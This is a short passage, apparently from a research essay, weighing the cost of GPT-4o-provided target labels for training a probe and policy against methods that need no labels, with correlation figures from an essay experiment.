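Avoiding target labels is also less valuable when a trusted language model can provide them. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for the 3,766 GPT-4o labels used for the probe that trained their policy. In the essay experiment, doing without target labels lowered the correlation from 0.855 to 0.556. Methods that need no target labels matter most for tasks where nobody yet trusts a model's judgment, which are also the tasks where it is hardest to check whether the methods worked.
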